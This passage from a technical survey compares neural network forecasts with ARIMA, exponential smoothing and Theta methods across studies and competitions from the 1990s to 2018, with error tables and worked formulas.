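The network forecasts clearly better only in the last row. The rule in the middle row is just as nonlinear in form, but the two methods tie because modelling the curve improves the forecasts about as much as estimating five extra weights worsens them. Economists at the University of Alabama say it is well known that a linear model may forecast better even when the nonlinear one matches the process that generated the data.

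Allende and colleagues mention another general drawback of nonlinear models, which arises in forecasting several steps ahead. Suppose the threshold process with slopes of 0.8 and −0.8 is now at 0. The forecast for next month is 0, and feeding that back into the rule gives 0 for the month after. But next month's actual value will be above or below 0, and the rule gives a negative number in either case. The correct two-month forecast is −0.64, which the forecaster has to find by averaging over many possible values for next month. With a linear rule, the errors above and below cancel, so feeding the forecast back into the rule gives the right answer.

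### Nine American series in real time

Norman Swanson and Halbert White, one of the mathematicians who proved the approximation theorem, brought networks into economic forecasting. In *A Model-Selection Approach to Assessing the Information in the Term Structure* (1995), they studied whether forward interest rates help to predict later spot rates, and found that networks could be useful for this. They then extended the test to nine quarterly American series, including output, profits, industrial production and unemployment, in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, first circulated in 1995 and published in 1997.

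Swanson and White designed their test with unusual care. Governments revise economic statistics for years, so a test on revised data gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time. Swanson and White fitted their models only to the first figure published for each quarter, which they took from the monthly issues of an official bulletin from 1960 to 1993. They made 45 forecasts one quarter ahead and 45 four quarters ahead for mid-1982 to mid-1993, each time refitting the models to a moving window of at most 76 quarters.

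Their network had the direct connections from inputs to output that Faraway and Chatfield had left out. The program first built a linear model, adding one lag at a time while a criterion similar to the BIC improved. It then tried adding up to five hidden units, keeping each one only if it improved the criterion again. If no unit improved it, the network was identical to the linear model. Any difference between the two therefore measures what nonlinearity contributed. The linear models could use lags of other variables, so they were not pure ARIMA models.

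The procedure seldom chose a hidden unit. In 10 of the 18 combinations of series and horizon, the reported share of forecasts using one was zero. The table shows the other eight. A ratio below 1 favours the network.

| Series and horizon | Forecasts using hidden units | Squared error, network ÷ linear | Squared error, network ÷ no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output, 1 quarter | 9% | 1.46 | 1.46 |
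| Consumption, 1 quarter | 7% | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Net exports, 1 quarter | 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production, 4 quarters | 4% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Bond yield, 4 quarters | 47% | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| Inventories, 4 quarters | 2% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Net exports, 4 quarters | 62% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 22% | 1.09 | 0.65 |

Hidden units lowered the error in four cases and raised it in four others. For real output, four of the 45 forecasts (9%) were bad enough to raise the average squared error by almost half. For bond yields, the network beat the linear model but did much worse than a forecast of no change. Net exports a year ahead were the only case in which nonlinearity brought a substantial gain and the network also beat every other method in the study, including the median of a survey of professional forecasters.

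Swanson and White concluded that letting the model change over time was useful but that explicit nonlinearity played only a minor part. They also found that their criterion was a poor guide to out-of-sample accuracy. The network scored best by this criterion on past data for every series, because the program added hidden units only when they improved the score, but it had the lowest squared forecast error only for net exports. The ratios near 1 mean little, because there are only 45 forecasts per series and those for four quarters ahead overlap.

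### Two hundred and fifteen series, then forty-seven

In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, Stock and Watson (1998) ran a much larger test, applying 49 methods to 215 monthly American series from 1959 to 1996 at three forecast horizons. Each forecast used only earlier values of the same series. The methods were versions of autoregression, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth transition autoregression.

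The last of these is a threshold model with a gradual switch. It mixes two linear forecasts, A and B:

F(t) = (1 − G)·A + G·B, with G = 1/(1 + exp(−γ·(s − c))).

Here s is a signal such as last year's growth, c is the value of s at which the switch is half complete, and γ sets how sharp the switch is. G is the same logistic curve as in a network's hidden unit, but the model uses it once, for a purpose the analyst has chosen. If s is growth and c is zero, A describes recessions and B describes expansions.

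The best single method was an autoregression with a unit-root pretest, which tests whether to difference the series before fitting. This is an ARIMA model without moving-average terms, and software could choose it automatically. *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, a textbook, reports that in the six-month results such autoregressions, with lags chosen by the BIC, outperformed a range of networks and smooth transition models on average. They also typically improved significantly on the no-change forecast, so the networks did not lose merely because the series were unpredictable.

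This is the strongest evidence of the period against networks on economic data, because it covers many series and the linear method won on average across them rather than in a few chosen cases. Networks may still have done well on some of the series. Stock and Watson found that combining the best method's forecasts with those from other methods improved accuracy, which suggests that the other forecasts contained information missing from the autoregressions.

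Teräsvirta, an econometrician who had developed tests for nonlinearity, suspected that the nonlinear models had not been evaluated fairly. Earlier studies typically tried several versions of each model and kept their form fixed. In *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions and neural networks*, Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) instead chose one model of each type for each series and let its form change as new data arrived. On 47 monthly series from the G7 economies, the smooth transition model generally forecast better than both the linear autoregression and several smooth transition models of fixed form.

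The networks had mixed results, depending on how the researchers built them. One approach starts from a small model and adds hidden units only while statistical tests detect remaining nonlinearity. *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks* (Medeiros and Teräsvirta, 2001) had set out a strategy of this kind. The other approach, Bayesian regularization, penalizes large weights and uses the data to set the strength of the penalty. At long horizons, the regularized networks were more accurate than those built by testing.

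The 2005 results weaken any claim that economic series are linear for practical purposes. They are weaker evidence for neural networks, because the model that generally beat the linear autoregression had a single, carefully placed switch. Such a model may be enough to capture most of the useful nonlinearity in these series. If so, a network's ability to fit any curve mainly adds weights to estimate.

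### Why detectable nonlinearity may not help

Statistical tests often find nonlinearity where forecasters gain nothing from it. *Neural network test for neglected nonlinearity* (Lee and colleagues, 1993) describes one such test, which uses a network. The analyst fits a linear model, passes the same inputs through hidden units with randomly chosen weights, and checks whether their outputs help explain the residuals. If they do, the linear model has missed some nonlinearity. Medeiros, Veiga and Pedreira (2001), in *Modelling Exchange Rates*, tested 14 monthly exchange-rate series and rejected linearity in 10. If all 14 series were linear, tests at the 5% level would reject linearity in fewer than one on average.

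A statistical test can detect curvature that is too small to improve forecasts much. Suppose a series has 400 monthly values, and the curvature missed by a linear model has a variance equal to 2% of the noise variance. A test aimed at the right kind of curvature would detect it about four times out of five, but a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would reduce the typical error by only 1%. A network with eight more weights than the linear model would lose this whole gain, because estimating the extra weights would add about 8/400, or 2%, of the noise variance to its mean squared error.

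The nonlinearity may also be strong but rare. If an economy follows a different rule in recessions, a window of 76 quarters offers only about four recessions to learn that rule from. Wan's network had to learn the laser's collapse from two examples, but its data had almost no noise. Only about five of the 45 quarters in Swanson and White's test period fell in a recession, so the test could easily have missed a model's large advantage in forecasting recessions, and one lucky or unlucky quarter could have decided the comparison.

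Finally, the pattern may not last. A change in tax law or in how an agency collects its figures can shift a series to a new level. A linear model fitted across the break leaves large residuals, and the test may reject linearity even if the series was linear before and after. A flexible network can then fit the jump as if it were a lasting pattern and carry it into forecasts for a period with no similar change.

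## Sample size, seasonality and hybrid models, 1999 to 2019

A network can forecast worse than an ARIMA model even if the series has no breaks and the pattern lasts. The forecaster has to estimate every coefficient from noisy data, and each estimate carries some of that noise into the forecast. Between 1999 and 2019, researchers tried to reduce this problem by training on longer records, removing the seasonal pattern before training, or using an ARIMA model for the linear part of the series.

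### What an extra coefficient costs

In the simplest case, a series has a constant level plus noise with variance σ². The average of n past values estimates that level with an expected squared error of σ²/n. The next value has its own noise, so using the average as the forecast gives an expected squared error of σ²·(1 + 1/n).

Least squares with k coefficients works in the same way. Treat the n past values as one point in a space of n dimensions. A linear formula with k coefficients can reach only a flat region of k dimensions, and least squares picks the point in that region closest to the data. The noise has variance σ² in every direction. The fit absorbs the noise in k directions and leaves the rest in the residuals, so the fitted values miss the true ones by σ²·k/n on average. For new observations with the same inputs,

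expected squared error ≈ σ²·(1 + k/n).

The expected squared error on the past data is σ²·(1 − k/n), because the model is fitted partly to the noise. Adding a useless coefficient therefore lowers this error by σ²/n and raises the expected squared error of the forecast by the same amount.

The models of the airline series were fitted to n = 119 observations. Estimating two coefficients, as in the airline model, adds 1.7% to the squared forecast error, and estimating 61 weights adds 51%. With 61 weights, the typical forecast error (the square root) rises by 23%, while the typical error on the fitted data is 30% below the noise level.

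The real 61-weight network's typical one-step error was 4.6 times as large in 1960 as on the past data, while the formula predicts a factor of only 1.8. Part of the gap comes from 1960 being harder to forecast, since the airline model's error doubled too. Another part comes from the formula's assumption that new inputs resemble the old ones. A growing series keeps moving to the edge of its past range, where estimates are least reliable. For a straight line fitted against time, estimation adds 4σ²/n to the expected squared error at the next point, twice the average of 2σ²/n over the past points. New inputs increase this added error even without growth. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, it rises from k/n to k/(n − k − 1) of the noise variance in a linear model, which is still 1.7% for two coefficients but 107% for 61.

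The formula also shows how many observations a network needs to predict better than a linear model. In the earlier example of a linear model with 3 coefficients and a network with 13 weights, the network predicts better when the curvature the linear model misses amounts to more than 10/n of the noise variance. At 5% of the noise variance, the network needs more than 200 observations, and at 1%, more than 1,000. If the series is linear, the network never predicts better. The required sample size therefore depends on the series.

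### Penalties, early stopping and averaging

The formula applies to weights that a computer has fitted as closely as it can, and forecasters have three common ways of holding a network back. A weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error that the computer minimises. In a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, the penalty multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

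d/(d + λ),

where d is the sum of squares of that coefficient's input. The noise that the coefficient brings into the forecast falls by the square of this factor. If the penalty halved all 61 coefficients of such a model, their cost would drop from 51% to 13%. But the model would also reproduce only half of every real effect, so a penalty pays only when most of the coefficients are doing little useful work.

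Early stopping has a similar effect, because it keeps weights that the data determine poorly close to their small starting values. The forecaster usually sets aside a validation set and stops training when the error on it rises. Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, point out that this leaves fewer observations for training. With 24 of the 119 months set aside, 61 fully fitted weights would equal 64% of the number of training observations instead of 51%. Of the 126 articles they reviewed, 29% did not report how the data were divided.

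The third method is to average the forecasts of many networks that start from different random weights. If their estimation errors have variance v and correlation ρ, the earlier formula for averaging two forecasts becomes, for M networks,

v·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ = 0.6, averaging ten networks leaves 64% of v, and averaging a thousand still leaves 60%. Averaging removes the variation due to random starting weights but not the variation due to the sample, because all the networks learned from the same noisy data.

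### Letting the sample grow

Most early studies provided little evidence about the effect of sample size. The median sample in Kourentzes and Crone's review was 234 observations, and a fifth of the studies used about 111 or fewer. The few direct tests gave conflicting results. Markham and Rakes found that linear regression performed better on small samples and neural networks on large ones. Zhang and co-authors concluded that sample size had no important effect on a network's accuracy, although more data helped reduce overfitting.

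In 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported that statistical methods forecast better than machine learning methods, a group that includes neural networks and decision trees. Their monthly series had 66 to 144 observations. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) suspected that this was too few for flexible methods, and tested the idea by varying only the length of the series.

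The researchers took 90 series of at least 1,000 observations from several fields and cut each to 1,000. They trained ten methods on the first 18 values and forecast the 19th, then added the 19th value to the training data, forecast the 20th, and continued to the end of the series. At every step they ranked the methods from 1 to 10 by MASE and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. In a second test, they used the methods to forecast the next 18 values at each step.

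The statistical methods ranked better on small training samples, up to 144 observations. With more data, the machine-learning methods overtook them in one-step forecasting. Cerqueira and colleagues did not specify the sample size at which the order changed, and they smoothed their curves over 50 steps, which would blur any exact crossover point. The next table gives each method's average rank over the whole run. Ten equally good methods would each average 5.5.

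| Method | Group | One step | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based regression | Machine learning | 5.11 | 4.95 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Statistical | 5.26 | 4.77 |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | Machine learning | 5.39 | 5.74 |
| Gaussian process | Machine learning | 5.39 | 5.24 |
| TBATS (smoothing with ARMA errors) | Statistical | 5.45 | 5.11 |
| Adaptive regression splines | Machine learning | 5.47 | 5.69 |
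| Penalised linear regression | Machine learning | 5.54 | 4.97 |
| Theta (smoothing with drift) | Statistical | 5.73 | 6.12 |
| Seasonal naive | Statistical | 6.28 | 6.98 |

Automatic ARIMA did well in the averages, ranking second overall and first at 18 steps, even though about 87% of the one-step forecasts came from training samples of more than 144 observations. In the longer test, the two groups became about equally accurate as the sample grew, once the weak seasonal naive forecast was left out. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that machine learning may need still more data at long horizons, or a better method than feeding forecasts back in as inputs.

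The study is also only indirect evidence about neural networks, because none of the ten methods was one. It classed penalised linear regression on ten lags as machine learning, although that is a linear autoregression. Rule-based regression, the most accurate method one step ahead, divides the data by if-then rules and fits a linear formula to each part, much as a threshold model does. The result supports the general argument that flexibility improves forecasts when records are long, but it does not show how a feed-forward network would have ranked.

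The smallest samples on the curve also put the machine-learning methods at a severe disadvantage. With ten lags as inputs, 18 observations give at most eight training examples. Long records mostly come from daily or more frequent measurements, since a monthly series takes 83 years to reach 1,000 values. A firm with ten years of monthly sales will therefore stay in the range of sample sizes where the statistical methods led, unless it enlarges the sample by training one model on many series.

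In *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, Riba, Malan and Mudimu (2023) objected to judging methods by averages over many series, such as the 100,000 in the M4 Competition. An average can hide a group of series on which the method that loses overall does better. A forecaster can use this only if some feature known in advance, such as length, identifies the group.

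### Can a network learn the season?

Removing seasonality before training leaves the network with fewer weights to estimate. A network that learns the yearly pattern from raw monthly data, using twelve lags and four hidden units, has 57 weights. If the forecaster first divides each month by its seasonal index, three lags may be enough, which reduces the network to 21 weights. The indices add 11 coefficients, since the twelfth follows from the others. With 96 months of training data, the formula gives an estimation error of 59% of the noise variance with raw data and 33% with seasonally adjusted data.

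Hill, O'Connor and Remus deseasonalised the M-Competition series in their 1996 test, which favoured neural networks. In 1999 they and Nelson repeated the experiment without deseasonalising the data, and according to Kourentzes and Crone, the networks' forecasts became significantly worse. Nelson and co-authors argued that a network could learn the trend and cycles better once the seasonal pattern was removed. Because the repeat changed only one step, the result means that part of the networks' success in 1996 came from a conventional statistical adjustment.

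Zhang and Qi made a fuller test in 2005, with five American retail series of 120 months and four industrial production series of 384 to 660 months. They held back the last 12 months for testing and the 12 before those for validation. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, then used the same series to dispute the result. The table gives the one-step errors from both studies as root mean squared errors in the units of each series, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

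| Series | ARIMA (Zhang and Qi) | Network, season left in (Zhang and Qi) | Network, season removed (Zhang and Qi) | Autoregression (Taskaya-Temizel and Casey) | Network, season left in (Taskaya-Temizel and Casey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 1,005 | 1,786 | 976 | 552 | 629 |
| Hardware | 100.7 | 105.1 | 49.2 | 25.8 | 35.7 |
| Clothing | 520 | 1,118 | 315 | 350 | 373 |
| Furniture | 124 | 227 | 99 | 180 | 173 |
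| Bookstores | 98 | 170 | 89 | 111 | 92 |
| Durable goods | 5.61 | 5.98 | 3.63 | 2.72 | 2.91 |
| Fuels | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Consumer goods | 3.96 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Total production | 8.94 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

In Zhang and Qi's results, removing seasonality from the data cut the network's error by 39% to 72%. The network had larger errors than ARIMA on seven of the nine series when seasonality was left in, but smaller errors on all nine after it was removed. They concluded that forecasters should remove both trend and seasonality before training.

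Critics replied that a network can learn seasonality if it has the right inputs. Curry argued on theoretical grounds that it only needs enough lags, and that Zhang and Qi's result could be due to a poor choice of inputs. Crone and Dhawan modelled monthly patterns with enough lags and no seasonal adjustment. But Zhang and Qi had included the yearly lag. Their inputs for seasonal data were lags 1 to 4, 12 to 14, 24, 25 and 36. On a retail series with 96 training months, using lag 36 leaves 60 training examples.

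Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tried 256 networks on each series, with 2 to 32 lags and 2 to 32 hidden units, and trained each from 30 random starts. They kept the seasonal pattern but removed the trend by differencing, whereas Zhang and Qi had subtracted a straight line. Their best networks had errors 10% to 66% lower than Zhang and Qi's networks trained on unadjusted data, across all nine series. All nine of these best networks had at least 12 lags, and seven had only two hidden units. Averaged over all 256 networks, errors were lower with differencing than with straight-line detrending on eight of the nine series. Some of the error that Zhang and Qi attributed to seasonality may therefore have come from the trend.

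This shows that networks can learn a seasonal pattern, but not that leaving it in the data is better. Zhang and Qi's adjusted networks still had the lower error on six of the nine series. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also appear to have picked the best of their 256 networks by its error in the test months, which biases the last column in the network's favor. Even so, an ordinary autoregression, whose order they chose without the test data, had a lower error than the network in that column on seven series. They report that the network won on eight of nine when they counted its best run instead of its average, but a forecaster cannot know in advance which of 30 runs will be best.

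The autoregression casts doubt on Zhang and Qi's ARIMA errors as well. On total production, their ARIMA model's error was ten times that of the plain autoregression. A well-chosen ARIMA model should not do so much worse, since it can include the same lags. If the autoregression replaces ARIMA in the comparison, the adjusted network wins on five series, loses on three and ties on one, which is a much weaker case for networks than nine wins out of nine.

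Preparing the data does not always improve a network's forecasts either. Faraway and Chatfield's network on differenced logarithms had forecast the airline series badly. Kourentzes and Crone found support in the literature both for and against preparation, but no statement of when either approach would be right. They noted that researchers had seldom asked whether a seasonal pattern was fixed or changing. Fixed seasonal indices suit a constant pattern, while seasonal differencing can follow a changing one. About four in five of the articles they reviewed did not report how the data had been prepared.

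For a short monthly series, removing the season first is the safer choice, because the seasonal indices are easy to estimate and are unaffected if the network's training fails to find good weights. The forecaster must estimate the indices from the training years alone, because indices estimated from the whole series contain information about the test year.

### Fitting ARIMA first and a network to what remains

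Some researchers concluded that the two methods should share the work. Ginzburg and Horn, in *Combined Neural Networks for Time Series Analysis*, had earlier trained a second network to predict the errors of a first one. In 2003 G. P. Zhang published a version in which an ARIMA model takes the place of the first network. It became the standard hybrid, and has four steps:

1. Fit an ARIMA model to the training data and compute its one-step forecasts L(t).
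2. Subtract them from the data to get the residuals, r(t) = x(t) − L(t).
3. Train a feed-forward network to predict r(t) from the last q residuals, r(t−1) to r(t−q). Call its prediction N(t).
4. Add the two forecasts: F(t) = L(t) + N(t).

The idea is that ARIMA removes the linear pattern, so any pattern left in the residuals must be nonlinear. The usual residual check cannot rule out such a pattern, because it tests only for correlation. On the chaotic series described earlier, for example, ARIMA would leave the whole rule in the residuals for the network to learn.

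Zhang reported that the hybrid beat both of its parts on three well-known series: yearly sunspot numbers, the yearly number of lynx trapped in a district of northern Canada, and the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. In *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid*, Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018) tested the methods on the same series and on Turkish electricity prices. They averaged 50 runs of each method that used a network, which is fairer than reporting the best run. The table gives their mean squared errors for one-step forecasts.

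| Series | ARIMA | Network | Zhang's hybrid | Hybrid ÷ ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 307.0 | 353.1 | 289.3 | 0.94 |
| Lynx (logarithms) | 0.0231 | 0.0241 | 0.0173 | 0.75 |
| Pound/dollar (units of 10⁻⁵) | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 0.98 |
| Electricity price | 652.7 | 617.5 | 594.1 | 0.91 |

The hybrid had the lowest squared error of the three models on every series, but only the lynx gain is large, and it was measured over just 14 test years. On the exchange rate, the chosen ARIMA model was the random walk, so its residuals were the weekly changes. Using the network to predict them lowered the typical error by 1% over 52 weeks. On the sunspots, the ARIMA model used nine lags and the separate network only four. The hybrid's lead over that network may reflect the extra years of history its ARIMA component used.

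Büyükşahin and Ertekin did not report results for a simple average of the ARIMA and network forecasts, which would have shown whether the hybrid's design mattered.

The hybrid design assumes that a series is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, and that ARIMA finds the linear part. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey objected that the two parts may combine in another way. If they multiply, the size of the nonlinear effect depends on the level of the linear part, but a network trained on residuals does not have that level as an input. They added that the residuals may contain no usable pattern. The ARIMA error is then already as low as it can be, and by the estimation formula, a network with k weights adds about σ²·k/n to it.

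There is a further difficulty even when the parts do add up. If the ARIMA model is a first-order autoregression with coefficient φ, the curve that it misses depends on the last value, x(t−1). The network receives residuals instead, and would have to rebuild that value from a long row of them:

x(t−1) = r(t−1) + φ·r(t−2) + φ²·r(t−3) + …

A later hybrid by Khashei and Bijari avoids this by giving the network the original values and the ARIMA forecast along with the residuals. In Büyükşahin and Ertekin's tests, its squared error was 29% lower than that of Zhang's hybrid on the sunspot series and 10% lower on the exchange rate series. It did slightly worse than Zhang's hybrid on the other two series.

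Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested the additive hybrid on their nine retail and production series, with an autoregression as the linear part. The hybrid beat the autoregression alone on six. Its largest gain was 11%, for bookstores, but its error on total retail sales was 32% higher than the autoregression's. The residual network for retail sales had 28 lags and two hidden units, giving it 61 weights, but differencing and lagging left only about 56 training examples. They report that a single model beat the hybrid on five series, but their printed averages show four, and a near-tie for furniture.

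The 2022 paper *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* went further, arguing that most real series may satisfy none of the assumptions behind such hybrids. It also proposed its own hybrid, as did Büyükşahin and Ertekin, who split the series with a moving average before fitting ARIMA to the smoother part. Their method had the lowest squared error of any method on the four series.

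Büyükşahin and Ertekin then reported far larger gains from empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into faster and slower fluctuations so that the forecaster can model each one separately. It cut the squared error of plain ARIMA on the exchange rate by 90%. Nobody could expect to forecast a weekly exchange rate that well from its own past. The technique draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs of the series, so a component's value in one week depends on peaks in later weeks. By their description, they decomposed the original series before forecasting the components. If the decomposition included the test weeks, the models had information about the outcomes they were supposed to predict.

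## Competitions with one network per series, 2000 to 2018

In a forecasting competition, the organisers prevent this kind of leak by withholding the outcomes until the contestants have submitted their forecasts. The third M-Competition, M3, was meant to attract more participants, particularly neural network researchers, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

### M3 and the Theta method

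Makridakis and Hibon's *The M3-competition* (2000) reported the results of a contest with 3,003 series, three times as many as in 1982, mostly from business and economics. Contestants forecast 6 values for each of 645 yearly series, 8 for each of 756 quarterly series, 18 for each of 1,428 monthly series and 8 for each of 174 other series. That makes 37,014 forecasts, 69% of them monthly.

The table shows the average sMAPE of some of the methods, using figures that Makridakis and colleagues reprinted in 2018. The errors do not rise steadily with the horizon, because the yearly series drop out after six steps and only monthly series remain after eight.

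| Method | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps | 18 steps | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Smoothing with a damped trend | 8.8 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins (automatic) | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| Automatic neural network | 9.0 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.1 |
| Single smoothing | 9.5 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| Naive, deseasonalised | 10.5 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 20.7 | 15.5 |

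The network and the ARIMA models tied. The network was slightly more accurate at one step ahead and slightly less accurate at 18 steps, so the M3 results do not support the earlier claim that networks forecast better at long horizons. The choice of ARIMA software mattered more than the choice between ARIMA and the network. The ARIMA score of 14.0 came from the commercial program Forecast Pro, restricted to ARIMA models, while three versions of Autobox scored between 14.4 and 15.3.

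Theta, a new method by Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, beat both. The forecaster removes the seasonal pattern, fits a straight line a + b·t to the whole series, and forms a second series that lies twice as far from the line as the data do:

y(t) = 2·x(t) − (a + b·t).

The forecast is the average of two others, one from extending the line and one from applying single exponential smoothing to y(t). For a long series, this average works out as

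F(n + h) = S + (b/2)·(h − 1 + 1/α),

where n is the last month of data, h is the horizon and S is the single-smoothing forecast of the deseasonalised data. If S is 200, the line rises by 4 units a month and α is 0.5, the next three forecasts are 204, 206 and 208. They rise by 2 units a month, half the slope of the line.

Theta is therefore single smoothing with half the long-run trend added. Single smoothing with a constant monthly increase is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a constant, so the ARIMA program was again less accurate than a method very close to a special case of ARIMA. Halving the trend also fits Makridakis and Hibon's 1997 finding that ARIMA forecasts extend recent trends too far. Theta beat the automatic Box-Jenkins forecasts on yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series in recalculated M3 scores published in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*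 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022).

### NN3, a contest for neural networks

One automatic program could not represent every way of forecasting with networks. In *Advances in forecasting with neural networks*, Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos (2011) reported on a competition designed to measure ten years of progress. They chose 111 monthly industry series from M3, with a balance of short and long series and of seasonal and non-seasonal ones, and hid the identity of each series. The competition received 59 submissions. The table gives some of the scores on the 111 series.

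| Method | Type | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Statistical | 14.89 | 1.13 |
| Illies and co-authors | Neural network | 15.18 | 1.25 |
| Forecast Pro | Statistical | 15.44 | 1.17 |
| Smoothing with a damped trend | Statistical | 15.90 | 1.17 |
| Autobox | ARIMA | 15.95 | 1.18 |
| Flores | Neural network | 16.31 | 1.20 |
| Single smoothing | Statistical | 16.42 | 1.21 |
| M3's automatic network | Neural network | 16.81 | 1.21 |

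Marc Wildi won overall on sMAPE, just ahead of Theta, with what Crone and colleagues call a novel, complex statistical method, which was not a network either.

The best network was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose hidden units receive their own previous outputs as inputs and so retain a trace of earlier values. The connections among the hidden units keep their random starting weights. The computer fits only the output weights, by linear regression, so the fitting cannot stop at a poor local minimum. Echo state networks outperformed every other method on the short seasonal series, which Crone and colleagues considered the hardest.

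Four of the new entries beat M3's network on sMAPE, but the comparison with ARIMA depends on the measure. The echo state network beat Autobox by 0.77 points on sMAPE and had a better average rank, yet it did worse on MASE. A method that is usually close but occasionally far off could produce this pattern, because a single sMAPE error cannot exceed 200%, while the scaled errors that MASE averages have no upper limit. The echo state network was the best of 22 entries from neural networks and related methods, and a forecaster choosing among them beforehand could easily have picked one that lost to Autobox on both measures.

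### Eight learning methods on 1,045 series

In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues (2010) asked the narrower question of which machine-learning method forecasts business series best. They used the 1,045 monthly M3 series with more than 80 observations and held back the last 18 months of each, which left 63 to 108 months for training. They took logarithms, removed the seasonal pattern, forecast one month at a time and averaged ten runs of each method.

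They prepared the inputs as one to five past values, as month-to-month changes, or as averages of the last 1, 2, 4 and 8 months. The table gives the sMAPE for each kind of input.

| Method | Past values | Changes | Moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron) | 8.57 | 17.88 | 8.34 |
| Bayesian neural network | 10.27 | 17.49 | 8.58 |
| Gaussian process | 9.47 | 16.54 | 9.62 |
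| Kernel regression | 10.41 | 15.77 | 10.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.35 | 16.85 | 10.34 |
| Support vector regression | 9.96 | 17.09 | 10.40 |
| Regression tree | 12.05 | 15.29 | 11.72 |
| Radial basis functions | 12.45 | 21.29 | 15.79 |

The feed-forward network came first, with 8.34, and radial basis functions came last, with 15.79. A radial basis unit responds only to inputs near a fixed centre, so it contributes little once a growing series moves beyond its past range. Nearest-neighbour forecasts have a similar weakness. They average the values that followed similar stretches of the past, so they cannot exceed the highest value on record.

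The winning network was often a linear model. Ahmed and colleagues let their program choose zero hidden units, which reduces the network to a linear autoregression. They took the idea from Balkin and Ord, who built M3's automatic network and found that allowing a linear model improved its forecasts. Ahmed and colleagues' program chose a linear model for about 64% of the 1,045 series. This share is calculated from the average errors of the other seven methods, which the study reports for the series where the program chose zero hidden units, for the rest, and for all series together.

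The feed-forward network also came first on the remaining 36%, with an sMAPE of 8.69 against 8.88 for the runner-up, the Gaussian process. The option of a linear model therefore does not fully explain the network's success.

The study included no statistical method, so readers could not tell whether 8.34 was a good score. Makridakis and colleagues later measured 8.58 for a deseasonalised naive forecast on the same series and months. The best network's error was only 3% lower than that, the Bayesian network tied with the naive forecast, and the other six methods did worse.

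The errors in the middle column are also hard to believe when compared with the naive forecast's. A model that works with changes can reproduce the naive forecast by predicting no change, yet all eight methods had errors of more than 15%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that differencing discards useful information about the level of the series. But the naive forecast uses no information about the level except the latest value, and its errors were far lower, so the lost information cannot explain the result. A possible explanation is that the program added up predicted changes over many months instead of adding each one to the latest known value. The column is therefore poor evidence against differencing, which ARIMA models rely on.

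### The statistical rivals return

The next test on these series began with an attempt to replicate a stock-market forecast. In 2017 an article in the journal *Neural Networks* reported accurate forecasts from a network combined with empirical mode decomposition, the technique behind the implausible exchange-rate results described above. Makridakis and colleagues wanted to replicate the result because stock prices are close to random walks, which makes accurate forecasts unlikely. They wrote to both authors and the journal's editor but never obtained the information they needed, so they decided to run their own comparison.

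They repeated the test on the 1,045 series, and added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks. One of these was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, in which each unit carries a memory, c, from step to step:

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g.

Here g is a new value that the unit computes from the latest input. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new value to add. A third gate controls how much of the memory the unit passes on. If f stays at 0.7, i stays at 0.3 and g is the latest observation, the formula is exponential smoothing with α = 0.3. An LSTM can also vary its gates with the data, for example to discard its memory after a sudden change in level. The gates give it a long memory, which an ordinary feed-forward network lacks.

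The next table gives the one-step results. The error on past data is the mean squared error as a percentage of the squared average level of the series. Computing time is shown as a multiple of the time a naive forecast takes.

| Method | Error on past data | sMAPE, one step | MASE, one step | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.30 | 7.12 | 0.47 | 36 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 | 0.47 | 47 |
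| Theta | 2.36 | 7.23 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17 | 0.53 | 47 |
| Feed-forward network | 2.11 | 8.39 | 0.55 | 83 |
| Naive, deseasonalised | 3.66 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 1.98 | 9.48 | 0.54 | 23 |
| Radial basis functions | 1.66 | 9.57 | 0.71 | 146 |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67 | 0.72 | 49 |

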